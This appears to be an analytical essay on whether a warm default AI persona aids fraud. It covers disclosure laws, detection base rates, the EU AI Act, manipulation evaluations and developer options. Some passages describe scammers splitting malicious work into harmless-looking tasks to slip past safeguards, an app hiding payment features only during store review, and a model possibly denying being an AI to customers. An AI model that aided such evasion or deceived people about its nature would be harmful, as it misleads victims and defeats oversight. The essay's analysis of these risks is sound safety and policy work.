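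In Claude's constitution, published in January 2026, Anthropic applies Claude's duty of honesty only to what Claude sincerely asserts, so a persuasive essay that a user requested doesn't count as a lie. Anthropic treats helping a user deceive someone as a question of harm instead, and wants Claude to behave like a good professional, who wouldn't deceive third parties on a client's behalf. Anthropic also tells Claude never to deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks, so Claude broke that rule if the dating apps' customers sincerely asked and it denied being one.

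Under both companies' rules, a model that knows about the lie should refuse to help with the landlord's letter, but it usually won't know. It could demand proof of ownership from everyone who wants help with a letter about a flat, but honest landlords would resent this and dishonest ones could forge a document.

### Laws on disclosure

American states have begun to require disclosure in conversations with AI. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) describes laws for chatbots that people treat as companions. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are in force, and those in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027. These laws focus on telling users that they are dealing with an AI, protecting minors, handling crises, and stopping bots from posing as licensed professionals.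 The details and the products covered vary by state.

State legislators introduced nearly 100 chatbot bills in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026). California has added duties for companion chatbots available to children, including risk assessments and age checks (Ashurst Perkins Coie, *Chatbot rules continue to evolve in California and Colorado*). The state's Right to Human Customer Service Act takes effect at the start of 2027 and applies to companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million. Lenta.ru, in a Russian report based on Ars Technica's coverage, describes the act in its headline as a ban on robots pretending to be people (*В Калифорнии роботам запретят притворяться людьми*, 2026).

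These laws should help customers of companies that intend to obey them. The dating-app studio advertised its service as fully human, so a state requirement would hardly have led it to add an honest label. A clear legal duty could still make such a company easier to punish.

Tobey and colleagues found that the companion laws all regulate AI systems that hold ongoing conversations with users, so they don't protect the person hunting for a flat from a letter sent by a person, even if a model wrote every word. Legislators could extend the disclosure duty to any message that a model has written or polished, but fraudsters would leave the label off. Honest senders who complied would seem less warm, as people in the disclosure experiments did, and a fraudster's unlabelled letter might look more sincere than theirs.

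### Looking beyond the message

If the deceit isn't in the text, someone has to look elsewhere. Several parties could, but each has only part of the picture:

| Who | What they can usually see | What they usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| The model | The request and anything pasted into it | Whether the flat exists, and what happens later |
| The AI company | Everything an account asks for, and how the account signs up, connects and pays | What the user sends, and how the recipient replies |
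| The messaging platform | Who writes to whom, and how often | The text, if it is encrypted |
| The bank | The payment and the account receiving it | The conversation that led to it |
| The recipient | The messages and the request for money | The sender's conversations with other people |

Gressel and colleagues recommend judging whole conversations instead of single messages. A program could look for intimacy that grows unusually fast and is followed by talk of money. This should work better than the filters they tested if one company sees both. In the compounds, a senior specialist takes over before the investment, so an AI company might see weeks of affection and never the sales pitch. If the worker pastes in one message at a time, the company may not even see the affection as a conversation.

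Signals from a user's whole account can fill some of these gaps. Anthropic argues for using them when discussing biological research, where the same question can help someone make a vaccine or a weapon. It concludes that a filter alone can't both allow the good uses and prevent the bad ones, because nobody can reliably infer a user's intent from such questions. The argument seems at least as strong for courteous letters, which have far more honest uses than virology does.

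An AI company can sometimes catch fraudsters without judging their messages. Most of the dating-app network's accounts belonged to proxy networks, which resell access to people who can't or don't want to sign up openly. Anthropic says it often shuts such accounts down through its general checks for account abuse. These checks are unlikely to flag a landlord with one flat, who has no need for many throwaway accounts, whatever the tone of the letters.

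Reviewing a user's whole account also helps when the user splits a harmful project into smaller tasks. In one phishing case, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but Anthropic's safeguards worked less consistently on the same user's smaller, harmless-looking tasks. Someone reviewing the whole account would have had a better chance of seeing that those tasks were part of a harmful project.

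But an account doesn't always correspond to one person. Anthropic found one that a reseller was using to relay requests from more than a dozen unrelated customers. In another case, the operator of a banned service returned within days. Some business customers also have agreements under which an AI company keeps no record of their conversations, which protects trade secrets but also hides misuse. Judging whole conversations requires storing and analysing them, and most of the people whose letters a company would read have done nothing wrong.

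### Why most alerts would be false

Even a good detector will mostly flag honest people if fraud is rare enough. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 companion services is fraudulent, and that a detector catches 90% of the fraudulent ones while wrongly flagging 1% of the honest ones. (These numbers are invented.) Among a million services, 100 are fraudulent and the detector flags 90 of them. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 honest ones, or 9,999. The share of alerts that are right is

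90 / (90 + 9,999) = 0.9%

A company that banned every service the detector flagged would shut down about 111 honest services for each fraudulent one. Catching more of the fraud would barely change this. Even if the detector caught all 100 fraudulent services, only 1% of its alerts would be correct. Reducing false alarms would help much more, but the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.009% for half of the alerts to be correct.

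The detector is still useful for deciding where to look. A flagged service is about 89 times as likely to be fraudulent as one picked at random. If each alert took a person ten minutes to check, all 10,089 would take about 1,700 hours, or 19 hours for each fraud found. A large company could do that, though it would be a lot of work for one small category of fraud.

Combining different kinds of evidence helps most. Suppose that the company has three such detectors, each as accurate as the first, and that their mistakes are unrelated:

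| Flagged by | Fraudulent services | Honest services | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first detector | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| The first two | 81 | 100 | 45% |
| All three | 73 | 1 | 99% |

But 27 of the 100 fraudulent services then escape, compared with 10 before. The programs' mistakes also have to be unrelated, or nearly so. Three programs that all read the text would probably wrongly flag the same honest but effusive companion app. One program that reads the text, one that checks how the accounts connect and pay, and one that counts customers' complaints would be much less likely to make the same mistakes.

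A company can also start with a group where fraud is more common. If 1 in 100 services reached through proxy networks were fraudulent, the first detector alone would be right in 48% of its alerts about them.

### Platforms, banks and recipients

A messaging platform can notice behaviour that no single recipient sees, such as one account sending the same "wrong number" message to hundreds of strangers. Fraudsters know this, and Gressel and colleagues found that they encourage promising targets to move to encrypted apps, supposedly for privacy. One insider described persuading targets to delete their dating apps by claiming to want a real relationship. The compounds also pay to get past identity checks, often $70 to $100 per profile. One victim can lose far more than that, so a platform would have to make profiles much more expensive to discourage romance-baiting. A smaller increase might deter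 fraudsters who need thousands of profiles.

App stores have a similar problem. The dating-app studio built a component that activated only during Apple's and Google's reviews and could hide the part of the app that sent payments to outside processors. Anthropic told both companies which publisher identities the studio had used in their stores and how the apps had evaded review.

Banks become involved when the fraudster asks for money. A bank could delay a first payment to a new account, ask what the payment is for, or warn that the account's name doesn't match the landlord's. None of these checks depends on how pleasant the letter was, although a victim who trusts the sender may click past a warning. Romance-baiting is harder for a bank to stop because the money usually goes into cryptocurrency. The victim's bank may see only a transfer to an ordinary exchange, and the theft happens in the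 next transfer.

Recipients can run their own tests. Gressel and colleagues suggest asking an online partner to do something that people do better than language models, such as certain counting or spatial tasks. These tests go out of date as models improve, and they don't work if a person is on hand to answer. Video calls are also weaker evidence than they used to be. One insider described a laptop with face-swapping software that let a whole team appear on calls as the same persona.

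A sender who passes has shown only that a human is present, and humans run most of these frauds. The person hunting for a flat needs evidence about the flat. They can insist on a viewing, look up the owner, or call the letting agency on a number that didn't come from the letter. They can also ask an AI assistant for advice, and they can give it facts that the developer of the sender's model lacks. The fraudster had good reason to hide the important facts from the assistant that wrote the letter, but the recipient can tell theirs that a stranger wants £1,000 before anyone has seen the flat.

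## Should choosing a model's persona count as a dual-use decision?

The term "dual-use" comes from export control. Governments that restrict weapons sales also require exporters to get a licence for certain goods that have both civil and military uses, such as precision machine tools, because they can help to make weapons. The controls cover machine tools that cut more precisely than a stated limit, but not ordinary lathes. Officials may also consider whether the buyer could get the goods elsewhere. American rules allow the government to drop a control if foreign suppliers sell enough comparable goods to make it ineffective.

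Biologists adopted the term "dual use" for research that could help someone start an epidemic. In 2001, Australian researchers who were trying to make mice infertile reported that adding a single gene to the mousepox virus had made it lethal even to some vaccinated mice. Readers worried that the same change might work in smallpox. In 2012, the US government defined "dual use research of concern" as research that others could foreseeably and directly misapply to pose a significant threat with broad consequences. Its policy covered only seven kinds of experiment on 15 agents and toxins. Someone could misuse almost any biological research, so the definition needs words like "directly" and "significant" to exclude most of it.

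People in both fields tend to ask whether misuse is foreseeable, how much harm it could do, how much the item adds to that harm, whether a misuser could get the same thing elsewhere, and what everybody else would lose through restraint. AI companies already ask similar questions. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which sets out how Google's AI laboratory handles severe risks, starts from the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm. It takes account of what other public models can do and calls for safeguards in proportion to the risk.

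The framework measures added harm against a world without generative AI, which is too broad a baseline for a decision about persona. A developer choosing between a warm and a plain default persona will release a capable model either way, so the fair comparison is with the same model in a plainer voice.

### How warmth and courtesy do on these tests

Misuse of a warm persona is clearly foreseeable. Scam workers have asked ChatGPT for warm and affectionate translations, and the operators of a Telegram bot advertised Claude for its emotional intelligence. However, a fraudster can't misuse a courteous letter as directly as a terrorist could misuse a recipe for a virus. For example, a fake landlord with a convincing letter still needs a listing, a bank account and somebody looking for a flat.

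The possible harm to each victim is serious, since they might lose a month's rent or their life savings. Fraud also has many victims, but most of their losses would have happened whatever the tone of the messages, so the total losses from fraud overstate the harm that warmth does.

The case for treating warmth as dual-use is weakest on the availability of alternatives. Fraudsters can ask a model to be warm, switch to another model, copy an old script or hire someone charming. Google DeepMind counts this kind of availability as a reason to think releasing a model adds little risk. But alternatives only help people who look for them, and a fraudster who has never thought about tone won't look for a warmer model.

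In biology, restraint means extra reviews or delays for a few laboratories. Making an assistant's letters plainer, by contrast, would inconvenience everyone who uses it to write to other people, though most only slightly. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much fraud the plainer letters would prevent.

### A million deceptive messages

Suppose that fraudsters use one model to write a million deceptive messages. Warm messages succeed 2.2% of the time and neutral ones 2.0%. If the developer made the default neutral, 90% of the senders could still get the warm tone by asking for it or using another model. (All these figures are invented.)

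With a warm default, every message is warm:

1,000,000 × 2.2% = 22,000 successes

With a neutral default, 900,000 messages are still warm and 100,000 are neutral:

900,000 × 2.2% + 100,000 × 2.0% = 21,800 successes

The warm default therefore accounts for 200 successful frauds, or about 0.9% of the total. Someone who compared only the two success rates would have blamed it for 2,000. In general,

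extra successes = N × (w − n) × (1 − a)

where N is the number of messages, w and n are the success rates of warm and neutral messages, and a is the share of messages that would be warm anyway.

| Success when neutral | Success when warm | Warm anyway | Extra successes per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0% | 2.2% | 90% | 200 |
| 2.0% | 2.2% | 99% | 20 |
| 2.0% | 2.2% | 50% | 1,000 |
| 4.0% | 4.2% | 90% | 200 |
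| 2.0% | 3.0% | 90% | 1,000 |
| 2.0% | 2.0% | 90% | 0 |
| 2.0% | 1.9% | 90% | −100 |

The difference between the success rates of warm and neutral messages matters most, because it determines whether a warm default does any harm. If stock courtesies made readers suspicious, warm messages might succeed less often than neutral ones, and a warm default would prevent some fraud. The share of senders who would get warm messages even without the default can reduce the effect but not reverse it.

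Nobody has measured that gap, because no phishing experiment has varied warmth alone. Researchers would need about 81,000 recipients for each version to detect a rise from 2.0% to 2.2%.

The 90% is also a guess, and it probably makes the default look less important than it is. It counts everyone who could get a warm message by asking, including people who wouldn't think to ask. If only half of them asked, 45% of the messages would still be warm, and the default would account for 1,100 frauds instead of 200. To estimate the share who would ask, we would need to know what fraudsters type when they request a draft. AI companies have records of some of these requests.

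We can also estimate how much inconvenience to honest people would cancel out the benefit of a neutral default. If each of the 200 frauds costs the victim £1,000, the total loss is £200,000. Suppose that honest people send 1,000 messages for every deceptive one, or a billion in all. The neutral default is then worthwhile only if the inconvenience to honest senders and recipients is equivalent to less than a fiftieth of a penny per message. If each victim loses £100,000, as some victims of romance-baiting might, the limit rises to 2p. This calculation treats a pound lost to fraud as no worse than a pound's worth of inconvenience spread over thousands of people, and many of us would give the victims more weight.

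### Arguments for and against the label

The case for calling persona a dual-use choice starts with recorded misuse. Ibrahim and colleagues come close to making this case when they warn about bad actors and empathetic systems. Opponents can reply that, as far as we know, the fraudsters in these cases mostly asked for the tone they got. That reply is weaker for translation, where a model may add warmth that nobody requested.

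Scale makes the choice of persona more important without favouring either option. Supporters can also point out that a landlord who learns to write kindly affects a few tenants, while a developer who adjusts a persona affects an enormous number of letters, so even a tiny effect on each letter could add up. But the benefits would add up too. If courteous drafts prevent a few quarrels between landlords and tenants, they will prevent a great many across all the people who use the model.

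Another argument for counting the choice as dual-use is that the developer is responsible for the default persona, since the developer alone sets it and the people who receive the messages have no say. Opponents can answer that the fraudster tells the lie, and that a developer has to choose some tone. A cool, official manner would suit a criminal posing as a police officer, so a formal persona would be dual-use by the same reasoning.

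The strongest objection is that if the label "dual-use" fits good manners, it may fit everything. Correct spelling and fluent Thai also help fraudsters. In the persuasion experiments, factual claims did more than rapport to change people's minds, so a developer worried about deception should probably worry about a model's ability to supply plausible details before its courtesy.

Supporters can reply that export control has the same problem and solves it with thresholds, so that ordinary tools like hammers don't need a license. A developer could likewise ignore ordinary changes of tone and review only those that make people noticeably more likely to comply with deceptive requests. I think this is their best answer, but it depends on measuring that effect, which nobody has done.

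They could also argue that counting successful frauds misses part of the harm. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) distinguish between the harm manipulation causes through its results and the harm of the process itself. On their account, manipulation wrongs people even when it fails, because it tries to bypass their reasoning. But a polite greeting in an honest letter isn't an attempt to bypass the reader's reasoning, and in a dishonest letter, the lie about the flat wrongs the reader whatever the tone.

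A developer who makes drafts plainer will achieve little alone, because fraudsters can switch models. But if every developer reasons this way, none will change. Writing about safeguards in general, Google DeepMind expects some to protect society only if all the relevant companies adopt them. A shared standard for persona would make sense only after someone had shown that warmth in letters does enough harm to justify one.

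On present evidence, the opponents' case against restricting warm personas is stronger. But supporters are right that changing a model's manners may also change the letters it helps users write to people who never chose to use it. That is a good reason to check how the letters change, whether or not we call the decision dual-use.

### Do existing rules cover a default tone?

The European Union's AI Act bans some manipulative AI. Article 5 covers systems that influence people subliminally or through "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", as quoted by Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog. The aim or result must be a serious change in how people behave. The law firm Paul Weiss says the ban concerns covert influence and applies only if significant harm is also reasonably likely. The European Commission's guidelines break the ban into conditions that must all be met, according to Arthur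 Cox, an Irish law firm.

The fake landlord's letter meets some of these conditions. The victim does something they otherwise wouldn't, and losing £1,000 may well count as significant harm. But the deceptive technique is the fraudster's claim that the flat exists. The model's default courtesy is hard to call a purposefully manipulative technique when honest landlords get it too, so the ban probably doesn't cover it.

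The Article 5 ban can still apply even if nobody intended to manipulate anyone, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. The word "purposefully" in the article seems to suggest otherwise, so the point is open to dispute. A company that trained a companion persona to win people's affection and then sell them things would face a much greater legal risk than one whose assistant writes polite letters.

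The EU also has a voluntary code of practice for developers of the most capable general-purpose models. Under the code, these developers must always assess four risks, including harmful manipulation, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The European Partnership for Democracy (2025) quotes a definition that covers "enabling the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" by targeting large populations or important decision-makers. The word "enabling" means the definition could cover messages that a user sends. A million phishing emails might count as targeting a large population, though one letter to one flat hunter wouldn't. The definition also emphasises significant increases in a model's capabilities, but a warmer default gives users nothing they couldn't have requested.

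The code could still help reveal a model's tone after harm has occurred. Its safety chapter, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires companies to report serious harm to property that their model led to, even indirectly, and to describe the outputs that contributed. If a victim's lost savings count as harm to property, such a report might show how the model worded the fraudster's messages, but only if the company found out about the fraud.

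Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its framework in September of that year. A model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations over the course of interactions with the model, reasonably resulting in severe additional harm. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes these as "direct human-AI interactions". Someone who reads a letter that a landlord wrote with the model's help has not interacted with the model. A romance-baiting program that chats with victims by itself would come closer to meeting the threshold.

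Even for direct conversations, the threshold concerns what a model can do when someone tries to misuse it. Changing the default tone doesn't change that. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a study with 610 participants in which researchers told the model to persuade people and gave it manipulative tactics. Some participants saw flashcards instead of chatting. The model changed beliefs and behaviour more than the flashcards did on most measures, but not significantly more than the earlier Gemini 2.5 Pro, and it didn't reach the threshold. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) still has a section on harmful manipulation, including outside testing.

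By contrast, in April 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under its Preparedness Framework, which covers severe risks, and left it to usage policies and other measures.

The manipulative tactics researchers look for don't include good manners either. Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people and counted eight manipulative cues in its replies about public policy, including appeals to guilt or fear, false promises and false urgency. Someone counting these cues might find more manipulation in the honest landlord's curt draft, which threatens to start the paperwork, than in the fraudster's considerate letter.

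### What a developer could do

A developer who wanted to reduce the risk has several options short of treating warmth as a controlled technology:

| Option | Cost to honest users | Fraudsters it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Use a cooler tone for everything | They lose a friendly assistant, even in private chats | Anyone who asks for warmth or changes model |
| Stay warm in chat but write neutral drafts | They have to ask for help with tone, and some won't | Anyone who asks for warmth |
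| Take extra care with requests for money or passwords | They face more friction over invoices, rent reminders and charity appeals | Romance-baiters who are still building trust |
| Test drafts before release | They may wait longer for new models | Everyone, unless the developer acts on the results |

Making the whole assistant cooler looks like the worst trade-off. People who want comfort from an assistant would lose it, and the letters might hardly change if their courtesy comes mainly from pre-training. A cooler assistant might make fewer errors, though, since the models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained to be cold made fewer than the warm ones.

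Training a model to use one tone in chat and another in drafts is more promising. Shi and colleagues trained models to vary their tone by subject, so a model could presumably learn to be warm when talking with a landlord and restrained when drafting the landlord's letters. A good rule might be to keep the tone of the user's text unless they ask for something else. For translation, this would make almost no difference to honest users, because most of them want a faithful translation. It would also stop a model from adding warmth that a scam worker neither requested nor noticed.

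When the model polishes a draft, the same rule has real drawbacks, some of them for recipients. The honest landlord's tenant would get "Pay by Friday or I'm starting the paperwork" with only the punctuation corrected. The model could offer a friendlier version, but that would also give a fraudster the idea of using one. If the user supplies no draft, the model has to choose a tone, and a plain, civil one would do for most business letters.

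A narrower rule would allow courtesy but stop the model from making up reassurances it cannot check, such as "Your deposit is completely safe". Honest senders would lose very little if the model included such claims only when the user supplied them.

The assistant could apply that rule most strictly when a draft asks for money or login details. It could also suggest adding a way for the recipient to check the request, such as a viewing before any payment. Many honest landlords would gladly include that. A fraudster would delete it, but the suggestion might still help if recipients came to expect such a line and grew wary when it was missing. However, businesses send many ordinary invoices, and people who see the same advice every time will soon stop reading it.

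Testing a new model on sample drafts before release would burden honest users the least. The developer could have the current model and its replacement rewrite the same set of drafts, some honest and some deceptive. Raters who didn't know which model had written each version would then score the versions for warmth, politeness and added reassurance. This would be cheap enough to repeat for every major release.

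Such ratings wouldn't show whether anyone was more likely to be deceived. When Akbulut and colleagues told Gemini to use manipulative cues, 30.3% of its replies about public policy contained at least one, compared with 8.8% when they gave it only a hidden goal. But the two versions did not differ significantly in how often they changed people's beliefs or got them to sign a petition. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* counts attempts at harmful persuasion, and a test of that kind would detect little in a polite letter about a flat.

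If the ratings showed that a new persona made drafts much warmer, the developer could measure what recipients do. Google DeepMind has published the materials for its experiments. In the finance experiment, people decided whether to stake part of a bonus on an investment plan, and those who had talked to the model did so more often than those who had only read flashcards. A developer could replace the conversation with either a warm or a plain letter and compare how many people stake part of their bonus. It should run the test in several countries, because people in India responded differently from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons.

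A study of 10,000 people, half with each version, could reliably detect a rise in compliance from 2.0% to about 2.9%. With 90% of senders able to get the warm tone anyway, a rise that large would mean about 900 extra frauds per million messages. The study would probably miss the smaller rise in the worked example, which meant 200.
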